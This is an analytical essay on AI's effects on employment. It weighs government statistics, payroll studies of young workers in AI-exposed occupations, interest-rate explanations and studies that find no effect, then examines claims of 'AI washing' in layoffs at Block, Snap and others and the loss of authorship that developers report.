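The best evidence on new tasks comes from a 2024 study by David Autor and colleagues, which compared government lists of job titles over time. It found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But many of the new titles are specialised versions of old ones. Medical stenographer counts as new, for example, although people had been taking notes for centuries. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of how people use Microsoft's AI, makes the looser claim that most people now work in occupations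 that arose in the last 100 years because of new technologies. Programming is one of these occupations.

The 60 percent also took 78 years to build up. At a steady pace, that is about 0.77 percent of employment moving from old titles to new ones each year. If AI displaced 10 percent of workers over five years, or 2 percent a year, new work would have to appear about 2.6 times as fast to absorb them. The comparison is rough, since displaced workers can also take jobs with old titles, but it shows why the speed of automation matters as well as its extent.

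We can't learn much from these totals about the people who lost their jobs. Most of the women who became secretaries in the 1930s had not been switchboard operators. An operator over 25 who stopped working did not benefit when a 17-year-old in the same city learned to type. If programming follows the same pattern, a student who has not yet chosen an occupation has less to fear than a 45-year-old programmer with a mortgage, even though companies usually cut entry-level hiring first.

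The machines in this history also could do only what they were built to do. When doctors began to want stenographers, neither the telephone switch nor any other machine could learn to take notes. People kept that work for decades because automating each new task required a new invention. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the forces in their study still apply, and they may. But AI can already transcribe a doctor's consultation, so a doctor who wants notes taken today may never hire anyone to do it. Engines could do everything horses could, and horses never found new work on the same scale. New tasks will protect people only if employers invent them faster than AI learns them.

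## Have programmers and other exposed workers lost jobs since 2022?

Whether programmers in the United States have lost jobs since 2022 depends on which official occupation one counts, the narrow one of computer programmers or the broader one of software developers. The typical developer earns about $36,000 more a year than the typical programmer, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The table shows how many of each the bureau counted in its survey of employers.

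| | Computer programmers | Software developers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 109,870 | 1,654,440 | 1,764,310 |
| May 2025 | 92,230 | 1,687,890 | 1,780,120 |
| Change | −16% | +2% | +1% |

Wagedex's *Computer Programmers Salary* and *Software Developers* reproduce the bureau's 2025 counts, and *Computer Programmers salary* and Singulariki's *Computer and mathematical occupations* reproduce those for 2024. From these counts, a journalist could truthfully write that one in six programming jobs disappeared within a year, or that the country gained 33,000 developers. Some employers may have only changed people's titles, but even if all 17,640 lost programming jobs became developer jobs, employers would still have added about 16,000 other developers. The bureau combines three years of responses in each count, so the figures react slowly to sudden changes.

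The government also surveys households, and FRED publishes the results as a yearly series. In that series, the number of full-time computer programmers rose from 325,000 in 2024 to 352,000 in 2025, while employers reported a steep fall. The household count is nearly four times the employer count, probably because many people who describe their work as programming have jobs that their employers report as software development. Bessen's record of 2.5 million developers probably comes from households too, since employers report only 1.7 million.

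In the household series, the number of computer programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 422,000 in 2022, or about 2.2 percent a year. It fell by almost 6 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, but 2022 was an unusually high starting point. Measured from 2021, when there were 387,000 programmers, the decline through 2025 was about 2.3 percent a year, close to the earlier rate.

The bureau expects employment in the two occupations to keep diverging, with 10 percent more developers and 7 percent fewer programmers in 2035 than in 2025. A year earlier, it projected faster growth for developers, almost 16 percent over the decade to 2034.

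Job advertisements usually react faster than employment. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reports that advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Raymond and Dillon found that large firms advertised fewer technical jobs after the contract reviews that led many of them to buy Copilot. The advertisements stayed up as long as before, which suggests that the firms wanted fewer people, not that they had more trouble finding them.

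### Young workers in the payroll records

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, kept only the firms that appear in its records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. That left 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, using the middle version of the Eloundou score as rated by GPT-4, divided them into fifths and counted the workers of each age. They report six facts:

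1. There is no sign of widespread job loss from AI. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 percent.
2. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in other occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
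3. The gap has widened, from 15 percent in July 2025.
4. It comes from slower hiring and not from more people leaving.
5. Young workers have lost ground mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people mostly use it as a complement, employment is flat or rising.
6. Base pay has hardly changed in response.

People who quote earlier versions of the study cite gaps of 13 or 16 percent. Those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they can't be compared directly with the 19 percent figure. The comparable earlier figure is 15 percent.

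The 19 percent calculation starts with 100 hypothetical workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, spread across occupations in the same proportions as in the payroll records. "Exposed" here means the two most exposed fifths of occupations.

| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 57 | 51 | −11% |
| Other occupations | 43 | 47 | +10% |
| All | 100 | 98 | −2% |

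If the exposed occupations had also grown by 10 percent, they would have had 63 young workers, and 51 is 19 percent less than 63. About half of that gap of 12 is an actual fall, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed, so the figure doesn't mean that 19 percent of these jobs disappeared. The comparison can also count the same person twice. If a graduate who would have become a junior developer takes a warehouse job instead, the exposed group shrinks and the comparison group grows. If such moves explain all the growth in the other occupations, the shortfall is only 11 percent.

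Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had left the age group by June 2026. The decline therefore reflects fewer people entering exposed occupations, which can happen without any dismissals. After 2022, the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth as in the least exposed fifth. Most of this change would not show up in layoff announcements. Over the same period, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

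Employment fell among young workers in occupations including software development and customer service. But the estimate hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out every computer occupation, so the result doesn't depend on programmers.

The contrast between automating and complementary use is their most direct evidence that AI is responsible. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by whether the person hands over the task (automating) or works on it with Claude's help (complementary). In occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less. The gap was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero above that. Higher complementary use had no clear relationship with the employment of young workers, and was associated with about 2 points more growth at ages 41 to 49. An interest rate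 rise or a bad labour market for graduates wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. Still, Yin and Ogut showed that such results can change a lot when the conversations come from another source.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than knowledge gained through practice. Graduates have mostly codified knowledge, while experienced workers have both. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge. But this relationship is no longer significant when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, so it may only reflect a few years of weak employment for graduates.

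Pay could in principle have fallen instead of employment. The records cover only base salaries, leaving out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot to software developers. Base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference narrowed towards the end. Part of that rise may only reflect firms hiring fewer low-paid beginners.

### Earlier trends, degrees and national surveys

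Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that their findings are descriptive and don't establish what AI caused. They give several reasons for doubt and partly answer each one.

Relative employment in the exposed occupations was already falling before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, peaking in mid-2020. This relative measure has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, and by November 2022 the measure was back to its 2018 and 2019 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a return to normal should have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years. That is a good answer to the claim that the pandemic boom explains everything, but a weaker one to the possibility that something other than AI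 was reducing employment in these occupations before November 2022 and continued to do so afterwards.

Accounting for education changes the results most. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything that hurt graduates could look like an effect of AI. The pandemic, for example, may have left recent graduates less well prepared. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the shortfall of the most exposed fifth against the least exposed shrinks from 18 points to 9. In a second sample of firms it shrinks from 19 to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They reply that AI may affect graduates more because it is good at what people learn in college, in which case accounting for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because no occupation in the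 least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, which leaves no unexposed graduate occupations to compare with the exposed ones.

A general hiring slump also affects graduate jobs differently from jobs that people often start at 18. Supermarkets hire many people at that age, so they would still have some 22-year-olds if they stopped hiring. Software companies hire graduates at about 22, so one that stops hiring for any reason will have no workers aged 22 to 25 within four years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they see a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21. These results make it less likely that a slump in graduate hiring alone explains the gap.

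The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, employment of young workers grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, a difference within the margin of error. The payroll records show a gap of 13.2 points over the same period. The table shows where the two sources disagree.

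| Most exposed fifth compared with least exposed, ages 22–25, 2022–2024 | Payroll records | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that part of the difference arises because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 answers to reflect immigration. Counting respondents without weights roughly doubles the survey's gap, to 4.7 points, still well short of 13.2. For programmers, it matters most that the two sources agree on professional, information and financial services, because about half of software developers work in computer systems design, finance or software publishing, which all belong to that group. The 19 percent is thus a poor estimate for young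 Americans in general, but both sources show a large gap for young office workers in these industries.

ADP's clients are also larger than the average employer, and the study includes only those that have survived since 2021. If new companies hire young people whom established ones turn away, these records would not include those hires. In a summary published with the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that estimates that account for changes in each firm's total hiring now depend more on how they set up the analysis. They do not consider any single study definitive, including their own.

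### Interest rates or AI?

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that this explains the payroll pattern better than AI does. When borrowing is expensive, companies become cautious and stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anybody. The timing of job advertisements supports their argument. Meng and Chen (2026) report in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that young workers in exposed occupations lost ground in a similar way around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when language models could not have been the cause.

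Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest rate explanation by accounting for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. The shortfall of the most exposed fifth barely changed, from 17.9 points to 17.8. But their measure of that reaction dates from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may not work well for software companies and consultancies. Their stronger argument is that the shortfall kept growing after rates peaked and started to fall.

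Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, tested the same explanation with government records that match workers to employers. The records list each worker's industry but not their occupation, so Tucker ranked detailed industries in each state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Employment fell mainly because employers hired less, a pattern Tucker found in most sectors of the economy.

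The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce had become smaller. An employer that used to have 100 young workers and hire 10 a year had a hiring rate of 10 percent. If it now has 90 and hires 9 a year, the rate is again 10 percent.

Tucker estimates that interest rates can explain at most a quarter of the relative fall in employment up to mid-2025, and finds that exposed industries are not especially sensitive to rates. Most of the decline would then have to come from AI or other causes, and Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels. Some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

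The drop in hiring also came surprisingly early. Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT came out, but companies could not buy Copilot until January 2023. The large firms in Raymond and Dillon's data adopted it gradually, and 62 percent had it by mid-2025. Hardly any employer can have replaced its graduate recruits with AI within a few months. Some may have hired fewer graduates because they expected AI to do the work soon. If that doesn't explain the drop, something else that happened at about the same time must have caused it.

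Raymond and Dillon offer the best way to separate the two causes, because firms with early and late contract reviews faced the same interest rates. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. The estimates imply that adoption reduces the share of junior technical recruits going into coding-heavy roles from 72 percent to 52 percent. The firms also became choosier about experienced engineers, hiring people who had about 1.3 more years of potential experience than earlier recruits and were more likely to have a master's degree or a doctorate. Hiring did not shift to India, the firms' main offshore location, so offshoring does not explain the fall.

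But Raymond and Dillon also found that firms that never bought Copilot cut their monthly hiring rate from 2.7 percent to 1.8 percent between January 2022 and December 2024. They conclude that conditions affecting whole occupations explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. On this evidence, AI reduced the hiring of junior programmers at large firms, but technical hiring would have fallen even without it.

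Economists William Rodgers and Kassens found a similar split among young people in general, in results published through the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Higher Ed Dive reports that they link about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, at a time when companies are doing little hiring or firing. Demand for new skills isn't the same as automation, so the figure doesn't measure displacement.

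### Studies that find no decline

Studies of workers of all ages usually find no effect on jobs. The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, compares how employment has changed in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, written by researchers who worked on an earlier comparison, explains that their method looks for disruption across the whole economy and might miss smaller effects. A fall in jobs for graduates in a few occupations would be one such effect.

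The Danish evidence is more precise because it comes from administrative records and a large survey of who uses AI. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, whose work is summarised in Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), found only small effects on overall employment up to 2024. In a second round, they found almost universal use of chatbots in workplaces that encouraged it, but still no measurable effect on earnings. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations has declined in Denmark too, but Meng and Chen note that the decline is not concentrated in the workplaces that encourage AI. If AI were the main cause, one would expect a larger decline there. However, a firm can hire fewer people because it expects AI to improve, and that could affect workplaces that don't use it yet.

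Finding no clear effect is strong evidence against one only if the effect would have been large enough to see. Meng and Chen asked how large it could have been. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, working Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their hours using generative AI and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. If employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, these time savings would have reduced employment by at most about the same percentage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) implies about 156 million jobs in May 2025, so the reduction would be 2.2 to 3.4 million jobs.

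Meng and Chen then checked whether studies like the Budget Lab's could have detected this. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Each hour that people work with AI saves them about 0.36 hours.
2. If all the saved time turned into job cuts, exposed occupations would lose more jobs than others because their workers use AI more.
3. With AI use proportional to exposure, employment in the exposed group would fall by roughly 4.6 percent relative to the other group.
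4. When Meng and Chen repeated the Budget Lab's comparison, employment in the exposed group grew by 1.3 percent relative to the other. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 5 percent to a rise of almost 8 percent.

A fall of 4.6 percent lies just inside that interval. The comparison therefore can't exclude the possibility that all the time saved turned into job losses, even though its best estimate is no loss. A second comparison, based on earlier work by Chandar, is even further from excluding this. In the bureau's survey of employers, the margin of error would have to shrink by half to two thirds to exclude it.

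The Budget Lab comparison narrowly fails to rule out full conversion. Meng and Chen express the limit as employment lost per hour of AI use, and the comparison allows a loss of up to 0.39, while full conversion would be 0.36. In a variant that removes an earlier trend, the limit was below 0.36 with 499 simulations but 0.38 with nearly two million. The result also depends on AI use being proportional to exposure. If people use AI more evenly across occupations, full conversion would produce a smaller difference between the groups, and the comparison would rule out even less. Meng and Chen's analysis of 22 broad occupational groups suggests that use is more even.

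None of this is evidence that the jobs were lost. The interval is equally consistent with a small gain, and a worker who saves two hours a week may spend them on other work or leave early. Chen and Stratton found no clear change in staff at firms that adopted coding agents. Meng and Chen calculate from the Danish data that at most about 35 to 45 percent of the time saved can have become lost jobs for young workers, assuming that those who use AI only because their employer encourages it save as much time as the average user.

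Averages across the workforce also hide how unevenly people use AI. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 55 percent of workers did not use AI regularly. The 9 percent who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all hours saved. If only their occupations lost jobs, the losses would be hard to see in a comparison that sorts all occupations into two or three groups.

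Lazer and colleagues also found that time savings rise with seniority, and that workers aged 25 to 44 are more likely to save time than younger ones. A senior developer might report saving time because she uses an agent for small fixes she would once have given to a graduate. The survey would not include a graduate who was never hired as a result. This would fit both the flat totals and the drop in junior hiring, though the survey doesn't show that it happened.

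### Customer service and clerical work

Besides programming, customer service is the occupation in which people most often expect AI to replace workers. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, found in the ADP records that the number of young customer service representatives has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, while the number of older ones has held steady or grown. In *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects fewer customer service representatives, procurement clerks, credit checkers and legal secretaries by 2034, partly because of AI. It expects more software developers because robots, connected devices and AI itself need new software. Demand for customer service is unlikely to grow in the same way, since few companies want more complaints, even if they become cheaper to answer.

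## Are the layoffs blamed on AI caused by AI?

Employment among young workers fell mainly because companies hired fewer of them, which rarely makes the news. Layoffs do make the news, and in 2026 many employers said AI was the reason for theirs. Critics call some of these explanations "AI washing", meaning that the company is blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes.

### What the count of AI layoffs records

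Most figures for AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gave. Employers first cited AI in 2023, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025). The latest *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), published on 3 December, lists 75,321 cuts announced in November 2026. Employers cited AI for 20,992 of them, or 28 percent, according to *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) in the trade magazine Human Resources Director.

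| Announced US job cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cited as a reason | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| Other reasons only | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| All | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |

AI's share of announced cuts rose from 5 to 21 percent in a year, while employers announced far fewer cuts overall. Government cuts fell by 92 percent, which explains about half of the drop in the middle row. The rest of the drop is more than three times the increase in AI cuts, so employers could have produced the whole increase by relabeling cuts they would have made anyway. The totals can't show whether employers relabeled cuts this way.

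The monthly figures also vary too much to track what AI can do. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and nearly 21,000 in November. A few large announcements can cause these swings. In November the Ohio-based consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Blumenfeld reports 16,807 cuts that month in consumer products and 15,790 in Ohio, both many times the year-earlier figures, so this one plan probably makes up much of the total. CME Group (2026) warns that the Challenger count doesn't separate layoffs planned for the near term from later ones, so a job that lasts until 2030 can count as cut in November 2026.

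Employers have attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI since 2023. Even if every employer gave the true reason, that would be at most a tenth of the 2.2 to 3.4 million jobs they would have cut if they had turned all the time AI saves into job cuts.

### Block, Snap and Intuit

In February 2026 Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". Kurtenbach (2026) reports that the shares rose by more than 20 percent in early trading the next morning. Dorsey also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). Nine months later there was little sign that this was happening. Total announced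 cuts were well below the 2025 level, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reported that new claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest since 1969.

Reporters soon found other reasons for the layoffs. Small (2026), in *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’*, recounts that Block's staff had grown from 3,835 in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022 and that its shares had fallen 40 percent since early 2025. The company had made large cuts in 2024 and 2025. Three weeks before the AI announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported another round in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*. Dorsey admitted that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic and had been wrong to build separate organisations for Square and Cash App.

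Overhiring doesn't fully explain the layoffs at Block. The Decoder reports that Block's gross profit per employee stayed at about $500,000 from 2019 to 2024, so gross profit grew roughly as fast as headcount. Dorsey's new target is more than $2 million per employee. A company that only wanted to undo its pandemic hiring would have little reason to aim for four times its old level. Dorsey evidently expected something to let far fewer people do the work.

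There is little evidence that AI was already doing the work of the people Block laid off. For 6,000 people to do what 10,000 did, each has to produce about 67 percent more, while the firms that Chen and Stratton studied raised their output of finished software by at most 12 percent after adopting agents. One Block employee, who helps colleagues use the tools, said that about 95 percent of AI-generated code still needed changes by a person, according to Human Resources Director's *Inside Block's major lay-off*. But code that needs only a small correction can still save most of the writing time. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist at Cash App, wrote that she saw "very limited gains in productivity". She had turned down an offer of a 75 percent raise to stay at the company, so she was not defending her job.

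Narayanan and Kapoor call the layoffs at Block and other software companies classic AI washing. They also suggest that Dorsey was deluded about AI, as chief executives often are, because they can build a quick prototype and don't see the work it takes to finish a product. But if he sincerely overestimated AI, then his belief in it helped cause the layoffs and wasn't a cover for them. Block's former head of communications, quoted in Futurism's *Block Bloat*, leaned towards thinking Dorsey was sincere, and described him as someone who makes big bets on early signals. On whether AI really explained the cuts, he thought that "nobody knows the answer — not even Block itself".

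The case for AI washing is stronger at Snap, the maker of Snapchat, which laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI and said it generated 65 percent of the company's new code. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an activist investor had publicly demanded cost cuts at the end of March, that Snap has lost money every full year since it went public in 2017, and that its shares had fallen by more than 30 percent in 2026. They also note that about 150 of the cuts fell on people in various roles in the augmented reality division, whereas cuts caused by AI should have fallen on programmers and other exposed staff across the company. This is the right kind of evidence, although it covers only about 15 percent of the cuts.

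Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, announced about 3,000 cuts in May, alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists linked the cuts to the deals. The chief executive replied that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing management layers and roles that mostly involved coordination. If that is true, the AI washing came from the press. But his denial is about as hard to check as Dorsey's claim, because AI might also reduce the need for coordination.

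### Cuts since the summer

By August some executives were playing down AI's role in layoffs. Quasa's *CEOs Distance AI From Layoffs as Cited Cuts Persist* (2026) summarises an Axios review in which leaders at Etsy, Patreon and Microsoft denied that AI had directly replaced workers but said it was changing how people worked. A company's explanation for layoffs seems to depend partly on what investors, staff and the public want to hear at the time.

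In November, companies outside the technology industry also began citing AI for job cuts. Procter & Gamble named it among its reasons, and the insurer Allstate called it a factor. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008. Both companies are in industries with a lot of routine work, so their claims are plausible, but Procter & Gamble's target for 2030 describes what it expects AI and automation to do.

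In Australia, the airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts as part of an "AI-driven" overhaul with the consulting firm Accenture. Duneja (2026), in *The AI layoff question*, reports that the plan also moves some office functions overseas and that a union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". The telecoms company Telstra cut roles in its own AI venture with Accenture and moved some of the work to India. When a person in another country takes over the work, AI has not replaced the first worker, though it may have made the work easier to move.

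None of these later cases is a well-documented example of AI replacing workers. To document one, a company would have to show which tasks the dismissed employees did, that AI now does them to an acceptable standard, and that contractors or overseas staff haven't taken over the rest.

### Cutting jobs in expectation of AI

The best-known evidence about motives for layoffs is a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives in 11 countries by Thomas Davenport, a business professor, and Laks Srinivasan, who runs the Return on AI Institute. Harvard Business Review published the results in January 2026. Of the executives, 21 percent reported large staff reductions in anticipation of AI, and another 39 percent reported low or moderate ones. Only 2 percent reported large reductions because of AI they had already put to use.

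Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes the researchers' report, which puts anticipatory reductions at "thirty times" those from actual use. That ratio compares the 60 percent figure for anticipatory cuts, which includes small ones, with the 2 percent who made large cuts because of actual use. Comparing only large cuts gives a ratio of about ten. The report's wording also covers "actual or planned" reductions, so some of the jobs may still exist.

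Narayanan and Kapoor present this survey as evidence of AI washing, which means blaming AI for layoffs made for other reasons because it sounds better. But an executive who dismisses people because she expects AI to do their work has given her real reason, even if her expectation turns out to be wrong. Their other evidence fits AI washing more closely. In one survey they cite, 59 percent of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people receive it better than financial trouble. Even so, a manager who emphasises AI may still be cutting jobs partly because of it.

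Other surveys also found that AI had directly removed few jobs. The economist Nick Bloom and colleagues surveyed executives in late 2025, and Charter reports that 5 percent said AI had reduced their headcount, mostly by less than 5 percent, while 4 percent said it had increased it. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount within a year, but only 14 percent in 2026 said that it had. Even so, 39 percent expected reductions in the following year. Such reductions may also be growing more common. S&P Global found that the share of large companies reporting AI-related job reductions had risen by 8 points in a year.

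Job cuts seem only loosely tied to how well AI works. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that 80 percent of those who had tried out AI or other autonomous technology had reduced their workforce, whether or not the technology was paying off. If companies were cutting jobs because AI had taken over the work, we would expect more cuts where it worked well.

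Laying people off early, in expectation of productivity gains from AI, can also make those gains less likely. A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) combined millions of employees' reviews of their employers with financial results and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. The study found that layoffs worsen employees' attitudes to AI, which are among the strongest predictors of whether AI makes a company more productive.

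### New York's checkbox

Since March 2025, employers that notify New York State of a mass layoff have had to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to it, and name the technology. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain that the rule covers, among other cases, layoffs of at least 250 full-time employees, or of at least 25 if they make up a third or more of the site's staff. The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first year and none attributed the layoffs to AI or automation. The state's labour department told Narayanan and Kapoor that by late May 2026 only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked the box. Its notice covered 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers, or 0.2 percent.

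Nationally, employers cited AI for 5 percent of announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 and 21 percent in the same months of 2026. Even the lower figure is about 25 times New York's rate. The periods and places differ, but a gap this large means companies exaggerate AI's role in public, understate it to the state, or both.

Companies have reasons both to blame AI for layoffs when talking to investors and to leave the AI box blank on New York's layoff notices. Block's share price jumped when it attributed its layoffs to AI. Ticking the box brings no such reward, and it puts a statement on record with a regulator. The head of an HR software company, quoted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), also saw "real reputational risk" in blaming a layoff on AI. A company that cuts jobs because it expects AI to improve can leave the box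 blank in good faith, since no technology has taken over the work yet. New York's figure is therefore good evidence that companies rarely admit to replacing workers with AI, but weaker evidence that they rarely do it.

### Why layoffs are a poor signal

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that layoffs are the wrong place to look for AI's effect on jobs. Dismissing people means paying severance, damages morale, and loses the knowledge that makes AI useful, so companies that gain from AI tend to hire less instead, as the payroll data suggest. But this also makes debunked layoff stories less reassuring. Suppose a company has 1,000 developers, a tenth of them leave every year, and it stops hiring. After three years it has 729, with no layoffs for Challenger to count and no notices for New York to file. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, nearly 90 percent of organisations had already reduced or frozen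 hiring in anticipation of AI, according to HRTech Cube's *Study*.

The stories show that AI had not replaced the people whom Block and Snap dismissed in early 2026. They also can't support the broader conclusion Narayanan and Kapoor draw from them, that AI will not cause mass layoffs once it passes some threshold of ability. If such a threshold exists and AI had not reached it by early 2026, blaming those layoffs on AI would have been just as unconvincing.

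People dismissed because their employer expects AI to replace them are hurt just as much, at least at first, if the employer turns out to be wrong. In research by the outplacement firm Careerminds on companies that had made AI-related layoffs, nearly a third had rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles they cut, and another 35.6 percent for more than half. Some of their leaders said that the AI tools had underperformed. A company that refills a role may hire someone else, and the person who lost it may have spent months without pay in the meantime.

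## What does the question of replacement leave out?

At the dental software company with heavy checking, nobody loses a job. Each developer used to spend 12 hours a week writing code and 6 reading it, and now spends 2 writing and 16 reading. Payroll records and layoff notices would show no change, so anyone who asks only whether AI replaced the developers will conclude that nothing happened. But the developers may like the job much less, and a graduate may find the job harder to learn. Where AI does save hours, counting jobs also doesn't show who gets the savings.

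### The work that remains

In their reply to Shumer, Vredenburgh and Wong also describe interviews with coders and other workers, from a project Vredenburgh runs with Marco Meyer. Coders feared becoming "babysitters" for AI, there only to approve its output and "mark work". Even people who could largely organise their own work had this fear, so it isn't simply a complaint about bossy managers. They worried that they would no longer be the authors of what they delivered, and that colleagues would stop seeing them as experts. One database manager insisted that "the ultimate output is my responsibility". Vredenburgh and Wong connect these worries, since people struggle to answer for something that a machine made and that they only partly understand.

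Authorship also has a practical use. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) said that when software fails in use, people who know the code deeply can repair it faster. Naur made a similar point, that the main product of programming is the understanding in programmers' heads.

In *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) interviewed 24 employees in IT, services and health care. The IT staff expected better working hours but less meaningful work. Interviews like these can show what people worry about but not how common those worries are. Vredenburgh and Wong do not report how many people they spoke to.

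They argue that these worries justify regulation that goes beyond health and safety rules. A developer who approves code she doesn't understand is in no physical danger and may have good pay and short hours, so the usual protections don't address her problem. LSE's project description, *Your Boss is a Machine*, adds that the regulation of algorithmic management, in which software directs people's work, has major gaps. The project plans to develop measures of autonomy that could show whether a rule works.

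Vredenburgh and Wong do not propose a specific rule, and one would be difficult to write. A law could require companies to give anyone who signs off on a release enough time to understand it. That would help with responsibility, but it would not make the developer the author again.

*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the labour market would solve the problem without a law, even though an employer that offers more satisfying work can hire people for less. In Gans's model, workers value both the usefulness of what they produce and the difference their own work makes. When a machine can do the task, the product is as useful as before, but the worker makes less of a difference because the work would get done without her. This is true even if nobody ever uses the machine.

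Suppose a developer could earn $100,000 in a job that means nothing to her. She accepts $80,000 to write software for clinics, because she values the work's usefulness at $5,000 a year and the difference she makes at $15,000. Then somebody invents a machine that does her job for $90,000 a year, which is more than her salary. Once it exists, she no longer makes a difference, because the work could be done without her. She now wants $95,000 to stay, so the machine has become the cheaper choice.

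If the inventor charges just under $95,000, it makes a profit of almost $5,000. The employer pays almost $15,000 more than before, and the developer leaves for the $100,000 job, which is worth as much to her as the old one was. The invention is profitable even though the inventor, employer and developer are $10,000 worse off in total. If the machine is too expensive to use and a contract already fixes the developer's pay at $98,000, she stays and bears the whole $15,000 loss herself.

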